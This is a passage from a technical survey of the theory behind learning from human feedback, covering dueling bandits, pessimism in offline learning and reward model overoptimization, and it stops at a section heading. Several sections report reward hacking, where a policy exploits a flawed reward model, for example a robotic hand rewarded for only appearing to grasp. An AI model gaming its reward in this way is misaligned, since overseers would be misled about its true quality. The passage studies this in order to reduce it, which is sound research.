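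That is slow, but the set of functions was infinite. At about the same time, Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, considered a choice among $K$ fixed options. Their algorithm compares a current champion with every rival in turn, drops rivals that are clearly worse, and replaces the champion when a rival is clearly better. Expected regret is at most of order

$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\log T$$

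where $\varepsilon$ is the margin above 50% by which the best option beats the runner-up. They also proved that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof requires some regularity in the preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model satisfies.

These algorithms were designed specifically for dueling bandits. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) showed how to use ordinary bandit algorithms instead. Theorists call this a reduction, which is a proof that a solver for one problem can solve another with a bounded loss. The reduction is difficult because an action's chance of winning depends on its opponent. If two learners play each other and both keep changing their strategies, neither faces a stable problem.

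Doubler, an algorithm by Ailon and colleagues, divides time into periods, each twice as long as the last. Within a period, an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses the right-hand action and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Doubler picks the left-hand action at random from those played on the right in the previous period, so the distribution of opponents stays fixed within each period. Ailon and colleagues assumed a linear link, under which an action of utility $\mu(y)$ beats opponents of average utility $\mu'$ with probability $(1+\mu(y)-\mu')/2$. If $\mu'=0.5$, an action worth 0.8 wins 65% of the time and one worth 0.6 wins 55%. Win rates therefore rank the actions by utility, and the bandit algorithm can treat a win as a reward. Doubler's regret exceeds that of the ordinary algorithm by at most a factor of order $\log T$.

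The same paper describes MultiSBM, which runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible opponent and avoids the extra factor when there are finitely many actions. It also describes Sparring, in which two bandit algorithms play each other. Sparring did best in all of the paper's simulations, although its regret bound was only conjectured. The reduction also works in the other direction, since a dueling-bandit algorithm can solve an ordinary bandit problem with at most twice the regret, so the known lower bounds for ordinary bandits carry over to dueling bandits. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) later extended the approach to preferences that don't come from hidden utilities.

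*A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that a reduction to an ordinary bandit problem fails if it treats each pair of policies as a single action and the result of their duel as the reward. The pair with the most decisive result consists of the best policy and the worst one, so a learner that maximizes this reward ends up playing the worst policy in every round. Its regret then grows in proportion to time, as it would if it had learned nothing.

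### From single actions to whole trajectories

Between 2019 and 2022, a few groups extended this theory to MDPs, where a person compares two trajectories. They called the subject preference-based reinforcement learning.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gave the first regret guarantee. Its algorithm maintains a probability distribution over how the environment behaves and over the reward of each action in each state. In every round it draws two samples from that distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both, and updates the distribution after a person picks the better trajectory. It assigns credit by regression, so an action that appears often in winning trajectories gains estimated reward. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret over $T$ steps approaches a rate of $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$. This result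 is asymptotic, so it does not bound the regret for any particular amount of data.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) filled that gap in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. Their method works backward from the last step of the task, running a dueling-bandit algorithm at each state to choose an action. They counted steps in the environment separately from human comparisons because comparisons usually cost more. Given a simulator and suitably regular preferences, finding a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best takes about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ steps but only $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

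Xu, Wang and colleagues also found that a judge who always prefers the trajectory with the higher reward can favor the worse policy. Suppose one policy earns 1 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but loses 90% of the comparisons. They proved that such a judge's preferences between policies can even be cyclic. For example, if policy A earns 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B earns 1, 6 or 8, and C earns 3, 5 or 7, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each five times in nine. The Condorcet cycles discussed earlier require several people who disagree, but this one can arise with a single consistent judge because the outcomes are random.

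Both of these guarantees get worse as the number of states grows, which makes them useless for text. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, moved closer to the language-model setting by scoring a trajectory as a whole. The score is linear in $d$ features of the trajectory and doesn't have to be a sum of rewards for single steps. This suits answers that people judge as a unit, such as a joke that depends on its last line. Preferences follow the logistic curve, and the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood. Regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, but the bounds still depend on the number of states.

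Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, assumed only that the environment and the preferences each belong to some known class of functions. Their regret bound depends on the eluder dimension of these classes, which is roughly the longest run of cases in which functions that agree on all earlier cases can still disagree on the next. For linear functions of $d$ features, it is about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm keeps every policy that might still be the best and tests the pair of policies whose comparison is most uncertain. Regret again grows like the square root of the number of episodes, and they proved that this is nearly optimal in the linear case. They also covered comparisons of more than two trajectories, much like the rankings that OpenAI's contractors produced.

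*Human-in-the-loop* appeared in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT. By then, published theory covered long episodes, unknown environments and very general rewards. In those respects, RLHF as a one-step bandit is easier than the problems theorists had already solved. This supports the explanation that they took up RLHF quickly because it suited their existing methods.

The mathematics was already largely in place, but these earlier papers weren't about chatbots. Their introductions mention robots, clinical trials, games and recommender systems. Two of them, by Novoseller and colleagues and by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, cite the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward by undesirable behavior. So these theorists were drawing on the safety literature before ChatGPT, although mainly to explain why rewards are hard to write down.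 Pacchiano and colleagues list robot training, stock prediction, recommender systems and clinical trials as applications. In January 2023, Zhu and colleagues listed the same four in the same order, with game playing added at the front and large language models at the end.

### An adapter from preferences to rewards

Each of the earlier papers on trajectories had its own algorithm and proof, which left open whether learning from preferences needed its own theory. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, argued that it mostly doesn't. They designed a preference-to-reward interface that connects a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the people who compare trajectories. When the algorithm requests a numerical reward for a trajectory, the interface supplies one, consulting people only when necessary.

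The interface needs a known link function $\sigma$ and a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. It works as follows.

1. It runs a random policy once and keeps the resulting trajectory $\tau_0$ as a fixed point of comparison.
2. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the interface computes the gap $r(\tau)-r(\tau_0)$ under every candidate $r$ that is still in its confidence set, the set of reward functions consistent with the answers so far.
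3. If all of these gaps lie within a small tolerance $2\epsilon_0$ of each other, it returns any one of them. Nobody has to be asked.
4. Otherwise, people compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a total of $m$ times. The interface takes the share of wins, finds the gap that would produce that share under $\sigma$, and returns it.
5. It then discards every candidate whose total squared error on the trajectories that people have judged exceeds a threshold.

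Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and the remaining candidate reward functions score an answer between 0.90 and 1.05 points above the baseline. That range is narrower than the tolerance, so the interface can return 1 without requesting any comparisons. If the scores for another answer range from −1 to 2, the interface requests comparisons between that answer and the baseline. If the answer wins 73% of them, the logistic curve gives a gap of about 1, and candidates that predict a gap far from 1 are likely to be ruled out.

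People don't have to be consulted often, because each consultation is about a trajectory on which the surviving candidates disagree even though they roughly agree on all the earlier ones. The eluder dimension limits how many times this can happen, and with $d$ linear features the limit is about $d$.

This leads to their Theorem 4. Take any reinforcement learning algorithm that finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best from $C$ samples, even when each reward is off by up to $g$. With the interface, the algorithm still needs only $C$ samples, and the number of human comparisons is at most of order

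$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

up to logarithms, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible range of rewards. One factor of $d$ counts the trajectories that people have to judge. The rest is $m$, the number of comparisons needed to measure each one accurately enough. The probability of failure at most doubles.

Separating samples from comparisons suits RLHF because a sample, which is an answer the model generates, takes only a little computing time, while a comparison takes a person's attention. Wang and colleagues point out that asking people about every sample would make the human workload grow with the length of training. Fitting the whole reward model in advance, as OpenAI did, avoids this, but without good existing data it requires a search of the environment at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. With the interface, the learning algorithm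 already does this search.

The bound is too large to be useful as a practical estimate. For $d=4{,}096$ (the number of features in the smaller LLaMA model), a tolerance of 0.1 and a slope of 0.2, the formula gives about 42 billion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wang and colleagues show that modifying the internals of a particular algorithm can reduce the dependence on $d$ considerably, in one example from cubic to linear, though the number of comparisons then also depends on how hard the environment is to learn.

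The slope causes the same trouble as in Zhu and colleagues' bound. If rewards can differ by 10 points instead of 5, $\alpha$ falls by a factor of about 146 and the bound on the number of comparisons rises by a factor of about 21,000. In long tasks, where rewards add up over many steps, the bound can grow exponentially with the horizon. Wang and colleagues suspected that a finer analysis could fix this but left the question open.

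They concluded that "preference feedback is not difficult to address given the existing knowledge of RL". This is an unusually clear statement that the problem suited existing tools, and it comes with a proof. It could also have discouraged further work, since researchers seldom get much credit for a problem that their tools already solve. Work continued partly because the theorem depends on assumptions, and each one that fails leaves a new problem to solve.

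### When comparisons cannot identify the best policy

Wang and colleagues prove that two of their assumptions are necessary. The link function must be known, and its slope must be positive everywhere, which rules out judges who never make mistakes.

A perfect judge always prefers the best of three outcomes to the middling one, and the middling one to the worst. A learner has to choose between a sure middling outcome and a coin flip between the best and the worst. If the rewards are 0.5, 0 and −1, the coin flip averages −0.25 and the sure outcome is better. If they are 1, 0 and −0.5, the coin flip averages +0.25 and is the better choice. Both sets of rewards produce exactly the same comparisons, so the learner cannot work out which option is better from any amount of comparison data.

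Noise solves this problem. If people choose the best outcome over the middling one 60% of the time, and the middling one over the worst 95% of the time, then the second gap is evidently bigger. But reading the size of a gap from a percentage requires the right curve, and here an unknown link function does its damage. Suppose people prefer the best outcome to the middling one 70% of the time, the middling to the worst 80%, and the best to the worst 90.3%. Under the logistic curve, this means rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Wang and colleagues construct another curve, made of straight lines, that fits the same percentages with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now offer a gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst. It averages about −0.02 under the logistic curve and +0.005 under the other, so the right choice depends on a curve that the comparisons cannot identify.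 (The printed proof has the two chances the other way round, which makes the sure outcome better under both curves.)

These results don't threaten RLHF in the plain one-step bandit, where the policy chooses its answer directly. For each prompt, it only has to give the answer that people rank highest, so the order of the answers is enough. Both counterexamples use a second step whose outcome is random, so they apply to conversations, where the user's reply is uncertain, and to a chatbot that has to choose between a safe reply and a risky one. Even in the one-step problem, the size of the gaps in reward between answers matters once engineers add the KL penalty, because the policy then has to weigh each gain in reward against the penalty.

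Assuming the logistic curve removes the problem in theory, but the data may not show whether the curve is right. In the example, the logistic curve and its rival fit all three percentages equally well.

### Preferences without rewards

All of this assumes that a reward exists. When preferences are cyclic, no reward exists, so "the policy with the highest reward" is meaningless. Wang and colleagues therefore give a second reduction that starts from an arbitrary table $M$, where $M[\tau,\tau']$ is the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau$ to $\tau'$.

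They replace the best policy with the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. To find it, imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy and each tries to have the preferred trajectory:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$$

Here $P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')$ is the average of $M$ over the trajectories that the two policies produce. The von Neumann winner is a policy that both players can use in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching to another policy. Such a policy always exists if policies may randomize.

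For example, suppose people prefer answer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60%, and C to A 60%. No single answer is safe, since each one loses to another. The von Neumann winner gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each. Against A, its win rate is

$$\tfrac16(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac23(0.6)=0.5$$

and it also wins exactly half the time against B and against C. It may seem odd that C does best when A has the most impressive victory. But A's victory is over B, and that makes B a risky choice. With B rare, C has little to fear.

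Germain Kreweras described the von Neumann winner in the 1960s, long before RLHF, and voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. A 2016 theorem shows that choosing by maximal lottery is the only rule that meets two natural conditions, one on combining electorates and one on handling similar candidates. Dudík and coauthors brought the idea to dueling bandits in 2015. Wang and colleagues note that the policy Chen, Zhong and colleagues assumed to exist in 2022 is a von Neumann winner, so their assumption always holds.

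To learn the winner, Wang and colleagues create two copies of the environment and give each player control of one. A person compares the two results, and the players receive opposite rewards. If the preference depends only on how things end, as when someone judges a cleaning robot by the state of the kitchen, each player can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary chooses. One algorithm receives 1 and the other 0, as in Sparring, which Ailon and colleagues had already noted is easy to analyze with such algorithms. If the preference depends on the whole trajectory, an existing algorithm for games with hidden information works with small changes.

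For a language model that answers a single prompt, this is the game behind Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and coauthors proposed in December 2023 with a KL penalty on both policies. Xiong's slides present a related method by Ye, Xiong and coauthors, who train a model that takes both answers together and estimates the log-odds that a person prefers one of them. The KL penalties make the equilibrium unique. If the class of preference models has complexity $d$, about $d$ rounds of $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons each are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the resulting policy is also within $\epsilon$ of the best one for the usual KL-penalized reward, so in this theory a learner loses little by not assuming it.

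A weakness of the von Neumann winner is that it can have a lower average reward than another policy. In the example from Xu, Wang and colleagues, a policy that always earns 0.01 competes with one that earns 1 a tenth of the time. With a perfect judge, the first policy wins most comparisons and therefore the game, despite its lower average. Wang and colleagues state that the winner is the highest-reward policy when a reward exists and the environment has no randomness. A single answer to a single prompt meets the second condition, but a conversation usually doesn't.

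## Fixed datasets and the principle of pessimism

A dueling-bandit algorithm chooses which answers people compare, so it can request more comparisons where its estimates are uncertain. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected rankings first, then optimized the policy without collecting more. If a reward model scores a bad answer too highly, optimizing the policy this way will not correct the error.

Offline reinforcement learning is the study of this situation, in which a learner has a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. Theorists made rapid progress on it in the two years before ChatGPT. Their main idea was pessimism, which Zhu and colleagues applied to RLHF.

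### Offline reinforcement learning before ChatGPT

Hospitals keep records of past treatments, and car companies have recordings of human drivers, but letting a learning algorithm experiment on patients or in traffic would be dangerous. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, gave medicine and driving as reasons to learn from existing data. The difficulty is coverage, or how well the data represent the actions a good policy would take. Most earlier guarantees assumed that the data covered every action that any policy might take, including terrible ones. Medical records don't meet that assumption, because doctors avoid treatments they expect to do harm.

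By 2020, engineers had several algorithms that worked without such complete data, though theorists mostly couldn't explain why. Some kept the new policy close to the one that had produced the data, and others lowered the estimated value of rarely tried actions.

Jin and colleagues distinguished two reasons why a learner might do badly. The data may contain little information about the best policy, which they call intrinsic uncertainty, and no algorithm can overcome that. The data may also include a poor action that happened to do well the few times it was tried, which they call spurious correlation, and they proved that pessimism eliminates this problem. A pessimistic learner ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimated reward minus a penalty that shrinks as data on the action accumulate. Algorithms that can explore usually add a bonus to rarely tried actions, so Jin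 and colleagues only had to change that bonus to a penalty.

### One lucky comparison

Suppose answer A is the best available, and people have compared it with answer B 10,000 times but with answer C only once. C is truly 2 points worse than A, so under the Bradley-Terry model it wins that comparison with probability $\sigma(-2)$, or about 0.12.

If C wins, the maximum likelihood estimate puts C above A. A greedy learner picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, so it picks C and loses 2 points. Its expected loss is at least $0.12\times 2$, or about 0.24. Another million comparisons of A with B wouldn't reduce this loss, because they contain no information about C.

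The problem gets worse as the number of rarely compared answers grows. With 20 answers like C, each compared once with A, the chance that at least one wins is $1-0.88^{20}$, or about 92%. The expected loss is then more than 1.8 points.

To see what a penalty does, count a win over A as 1 and a loss as 0, and give A itself a score of 0.5. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the penalty

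$$b(y)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N(y)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of answers, $N(y)$ is the number of observations of answer $y$, and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of error. With three answers and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty for a single comparison is about 1.55. C's perfect record therefore counts as $1-1.55=-0.55$, well below 0.5, and the learner picks A. C would have to win ten comparisons out of ten to overtake A, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

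Pessimism can make a learner reject a better option. If C were 2 points better than A, the greedy learner would choose C 88% of the time, while the pessimistic learner would stay with A and miss out on the 2 points. So the penalty makes sense only if thinly tested options are mostly bad or very numerous. Both are plausible for text, since a language model can produce far more answers than anyone could test, and most strings of words are worse than what a trained model usually writes.

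### Why the penalty works

The general argument takes one line. Suppose every estimate $\hat r(y)$ is within $b(y)$ of the true reward $r(y)$. Let $y^\star$ be the best answer and $\hat y$ the one with the highest value of $\hat r-b$. Then

$$r(y^\star)-r(\hat y)\;\le\; r(y^\star)-\big[\hat r(\hat y)-b(\hat y)\big]\;\le\; r(y^\star)-\big[\hat r(y^\star)-b(y^\star)\big]\;\le\; 2b(y^\star)$$

The first inequality holds because a lower confidence bound is never above the true reward. The next holds because the learner chose the answer with the highest lower bound, $\hat y$, and the last because the estimate for $y^\star$ is off by at most $b(y^\star)$. This bound on the loss therefore depends only on how much data there are about the best answer. For a greedy learner, the same reasoning gives $b(y^\star)+b(\hat y)$, and there may be almost no data about $\hat y$.

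Rashidinejad and colleagues turned this into a condition on the dataset called single-policy concentrability. Their coefficient $C^\star$ is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action and how often that action appears in the data. With a single prompt, if the best answer makes up a quarter of the data, $C^\star=4$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic learner's loss is with high probability at most

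$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\log(2K/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $N$ is now the size of the whole dataset. With $C^\star=4$, three answers, 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 0.09. Rashidinejad and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on the rate $\sqrt{C^\star/N}$ when $C^\star$ is at least 2, apart from logarithmic factors.

"Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning: A Tale of Pessimism" (2021) showed that a greedy learner, which picks the action with the highest average reward in the data, can fail even on very favorable data. In one example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5 and makes up most of the dataset. Each of the other actions gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If there are enough of these, some will appear only once or twice and give 1 each time. The greedy learner will then choose one of them, and its expected reward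 will be 0.25 lower than the best action's. The paper also proved that, for any dataset size of 500 or more, there are problems in which the best action makes up more than 90% of the data and the greedy learner's expected reward is still nearly 0.3 below the best possible.

Pessimism isn't always the best choice. If there is only one context and the learner knows that the best action makes up more than half the data, it can copy the most common action, and its error falls exponentially with the amount of data. This is imitation learning, the idea behind supervised fine-tuning. But Rashidinejad and colleagues found that with two or more contexts, pessimism achieves the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, whether or not the data come from experts.

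These results were recent when ChatGPT came out. Zhu and colleagues cite eight papers on pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, all from 2021 or 2022, including one from November 2022. Zhu and Jiao had worked on the paper with Rashidinejad, so they already knew both the policy argument and the estimator.

RLHF had also come to fit offline theory better since 2017. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people kept comparing new clips while the agent trained, so the data weren't fixed. OpenAI's description of InstructGPT separated the stages, so fitting the policy looked like an offline problem. That description was public months before ChatGPT, though, so the better fit doesn't explain why theorists waited.

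### Pessimism for comparisons

Offline reinforcement learning normally assumes the dataset contains numerical rewards. Zhu and colleagues had only comparisons, but their error bound for the MLE already gave them a confidence set of plausible weight vectors $\theta$ around the estimate $\hat\theta$. Their pessimistic MLE works in three steps.

1. It computes $\hat\theta$ and the radius $f$ of the confidence set from the bound.
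2. For each policy, it finds the lowest average reward that any weight vector in the set would give.
3. It returns the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

The minimum in the middle step has an explicit formula. If $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the answers that policy $\pi$ gives, the pessimistic value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=(\bar\phi(\pi)-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\,\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi)-v)\big\|$$

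The first part is the estimated reward, and the second is the penalty. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ records which feature differences labelers have seen, so the penalty is large for policies whose features differ from $v$ in directions that few comparisons tested.

The vector $v$ is a baseline. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so penalizing uncertainty about the absolute level makes little sense. Suppose two answers have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing them shows the value of the second feature but nothing about the first, which they share. Without a baseline, the penalty for the first answer can be arbitrarily large, but if the second answer is the baseline, the shared feature cancels and the penalty is moderate. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

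Their Theorem 3.2 gives the guarantee for the resulting policy $\hat\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its suboptimality is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}\;\cdot\;\big\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi^\star)-v)\big\|$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\pi^\star$ is the best policy. The square root is the earlier bound on estimation error, with the same $d$, $n$ and $\gamma$. The other factor measures coverage. It is the counterpart of $C^\star$, and it involves only the best policy, for the same reason as in the one-line proof.

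The three-answer example shows how the two factors interact. Suppose each answer has its own feature, A is the baseline, and all but one of a million comparisons are between A and B. The coverage factor is then about 1 for B and 1,000 for C. As people compare A with B more often, the estimation factor falls like $1/\sqrt n$, but C's coverage factor rises like $\sqrt n$. These changes cancel, so the penalty on C stays the same until someone tests C again.

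Theorem 3.9 shows that the plain MLE needs this protection. Its proof uses four answers and two features that matter. For illustration, one feature could be an invented citation, worth −1 point, and the other a worked example, worth 0.1 points.

| Answer | Invented citation | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 |

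People compare answers 1 and 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and they compare answers 2 and 3 once. Answer 2 wins that single comparison about 27% of the time. When it does, the MLE gives a positive weight to invented citations, and the greedy policy chooses answer 1 or 2, which costs at least a full point. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 points in expectation for every $n$ above 1. (One step of the written proof assumes $n$ above 500, but a direct calculation shows that the example works for smaller $n$ too, with an expected loss of at least a quarter of a point.)

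In the same example, with high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. The learner can find answer 4 even though the data contain no comparisons involving it. Answers 1 and 2 differ only in the worked example, so the learner can estimate its value by comparing them, and the linear model applies that estimate to answer 4. Under a linear reward model, coverage therefore depends on features instead of individual answers. A theory of text needs something like this, because almost every answer a chatbot gives is new.

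Theorem 3.10 is the matching lower bound. Consider all problems in which the coverage factor is at most $\Lambda$. For large enough $n$, every method, pessimistic or not, has a suboptimality of at least

$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

in some of them, where $c$ is a constant. The proof gives each of $d/3$ prompts two candidate answers that are hard to tell apart, and makes comparisons involving one of them rare. Since the upper bound has the same dependence on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$, the pessimistic MLE is minimax optimal up to constants. Doubling $\Lambda$ means that people have to supply four times as many comparisons.

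Zhu and colleagues simulated the four-answer example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. As the data grew, the MLE's estimation error fell but its policy remained poor; the pessimistic policy's loss shrank toward zero. The simulation illustrates the theorem well, but it isn't evidence about language models, because the example was built to make the MLE fail.

In May 2023, Zhan, Uehara and coauthors' *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* extended the approach from linear rewards to a general class of reward functions, which can score a whole trajectory instead of adding up rewards for single steps. Their algorithm also fits the reward by maximum likelihood and then plans for the worst reward function in a confidence set. It can compete with any policy that the data cover. They proved that covering each step separately, which can be enough when a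 learner sees numerical rewards, isn't enough when people compare whole trajectories. The guarantee is much more general than Zhu and colleagues', but finding the worst function in a general class is usually computationally intractable.

### Overoptimization in numbers

Zhu and colleagues connected their theorem to an experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI published in October 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The OpenAI researchers wanted to measure how true quality changes as a policy's learned reward increases. Doing this with people would have required a huge number of labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth.

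The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues held back 10% of the pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The optimizers were PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest.

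In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. To take made-up numbers, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at $d=2.5$. By $d=5$ the whole gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-$n$ using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $n=60{,}000$, so it was a genuine prediction.

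They also found that proxies of any size barely beat chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, which agrees with the theory of thin data. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which also agrees with the theory. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

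Ordinary noise in the proxy score would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is really about 2 points above average. The policy improves less than it seems to, but raising the proxy score never lowers the gold score. Some errors must therefore get worse as the policy moves away from the data.

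The theorems still match the experiment only loosely. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the error grows with the number of features, but in the experiment, larger reward models trained on the same amount of data overoptimized less. Larger models presumably have better features, and a theory that takes the features as given can't account for that improvement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found much the same pattern in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing that model doesn't remove the problem. With GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold model, the formula for reinforcement learning fit the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

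Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached, with $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%.

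Their theory accounts for this with a simple model in which the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The data then give no information about answers that no one has compared, so a learner can at best choose the highest-reward answer among the at most $2M$ in the data. The expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only like $s\sqrt{2\log(2M)}$. The gain is also at most $s\sqrt{2D}$ if the policy's divergence from the reference policy is limited to $D$. Engineers should therefore let $D$ grow about as fast as $\log M$, because a smaller limit wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

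The evidence for the exact curve is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to $\log M$ fit almost as well, and Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the law on human preferences. The independence assumption also excludes the kind of generalization that let Zhu and colleagues' learner find answer 4. But Aouad and colleagues' paper gives engineers a usable rule for how far to optimize, which the 2023 theorems did not.

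### Errors that more data cannot reveal

Penalizing estimates based on little data works only if more data makes them more accurate. Suppose labelers overrate long answers by half a point per page. With a million comparisons, the confidence interval for the weight on length becomes very narrow but is centered half a point too high. The penalty almost vanishes, so a pessimistic learner produces answers about as long as a greedy one does.

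Pessimism might therefore have reduced the part of ChatGPT's verbosity that came from overoptimization, but not the part that came from the trainers' own preference for long answers, because that preference is present throughout the data. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want, since its gold model labels every pair correctly by definition. As an example of that difference, they mention an earlier case in which people rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

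The form of the reward model can cause a similar problem. When Zhu and colleagues let the reward depend nonlinearly on its parameters, as in a neural network, their error bound contained a term that doesn't shrink with more data, and they left open how to remove it. Their confidence sets are therefore of little use for a real reward model, even if the labelers are perfect.

Theorists first studied the part of reward error that behaves like a statistical problem, which is the part pessimism handles. This suggests that the statistics drew them in, at least partly. Someone worried mainly about deceptive answers might have started with the robotic hand example. But sparse data can make a policy worse while its measured reward improves, so the work was relevant to safety whether or not safety motivated it.

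### Pessimistic methods in practice

Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that engineers may be unable to apply their algorithm directly to neural networks, and listed several approximations from offline reinforcement learning. A more popular idea in RLHF research was the reward ensemble, in which engineers train several reward models on the same comparisons and treat disagreement among them as a sign of sparse data. They can then score each answer by the lowest reward any model gives it, or subtract a penalty for disagreement.

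*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., ICLR 2024) tested this in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues. Pessimistic scoring almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling and reduced it with PPO. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) reported less encouraging results. Ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when their members came from separate pretraining runs, but some kinds of reward hacking survived because all the members made the same mistake and their agreement looked like certainty. The same problem arises when every labeler overrates length.

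In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and coauthors proved that best-of-$n$ sampling can get worse as $n$ grows and designed a pessimistic alternative that avoids this. Aouad and colleagues cite all three papers as evidence that pessimism and ensembles can reduce overoptimization.

Even so, the usual safeguard in 2026 is a KL penalty that keeps the trained policy close to its reference policy. Aouad and colleagues describe a consensus that the policy should stay within a set divergence of the reference, and Liu and colleagues present the KL penalty as the common way to stop a policy from exploiting an imperfect reward model. The penalty requires only the reference policy, while an ensemble requires engineers to train and run several large reward models. Engineers can also collect more data where it is thin. Gao and colleagues recommend periodically gathering fresh comparisons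 and training a new reward model. In the example above, a few more comparisons between A and C would show that C is the worse answer.

Theory had less effect on practice here than one might infer from the optimality results. OpenAI was using the KL penalty before anyone had proved a theorem about pessimism in RLHF, and Zhu and colleagues offered their analysis partly to justify the penalty.

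## The KL penalty and the limits of the existing tools

Most of the guarantees described so far are for a learner that only maximizes reward. OpenAI maximized the reward minus a KL penalty. In 2023, theorists could reuse bandit proofs almost unchanged by leaving the penalty out. But the penalty changes which policy is best and how much data a learner needs to find it. Theorists didn't show this for RLHF until late 2024, and some of the mathematics wasn't in the bandit literature.

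### The best policy under the penalty

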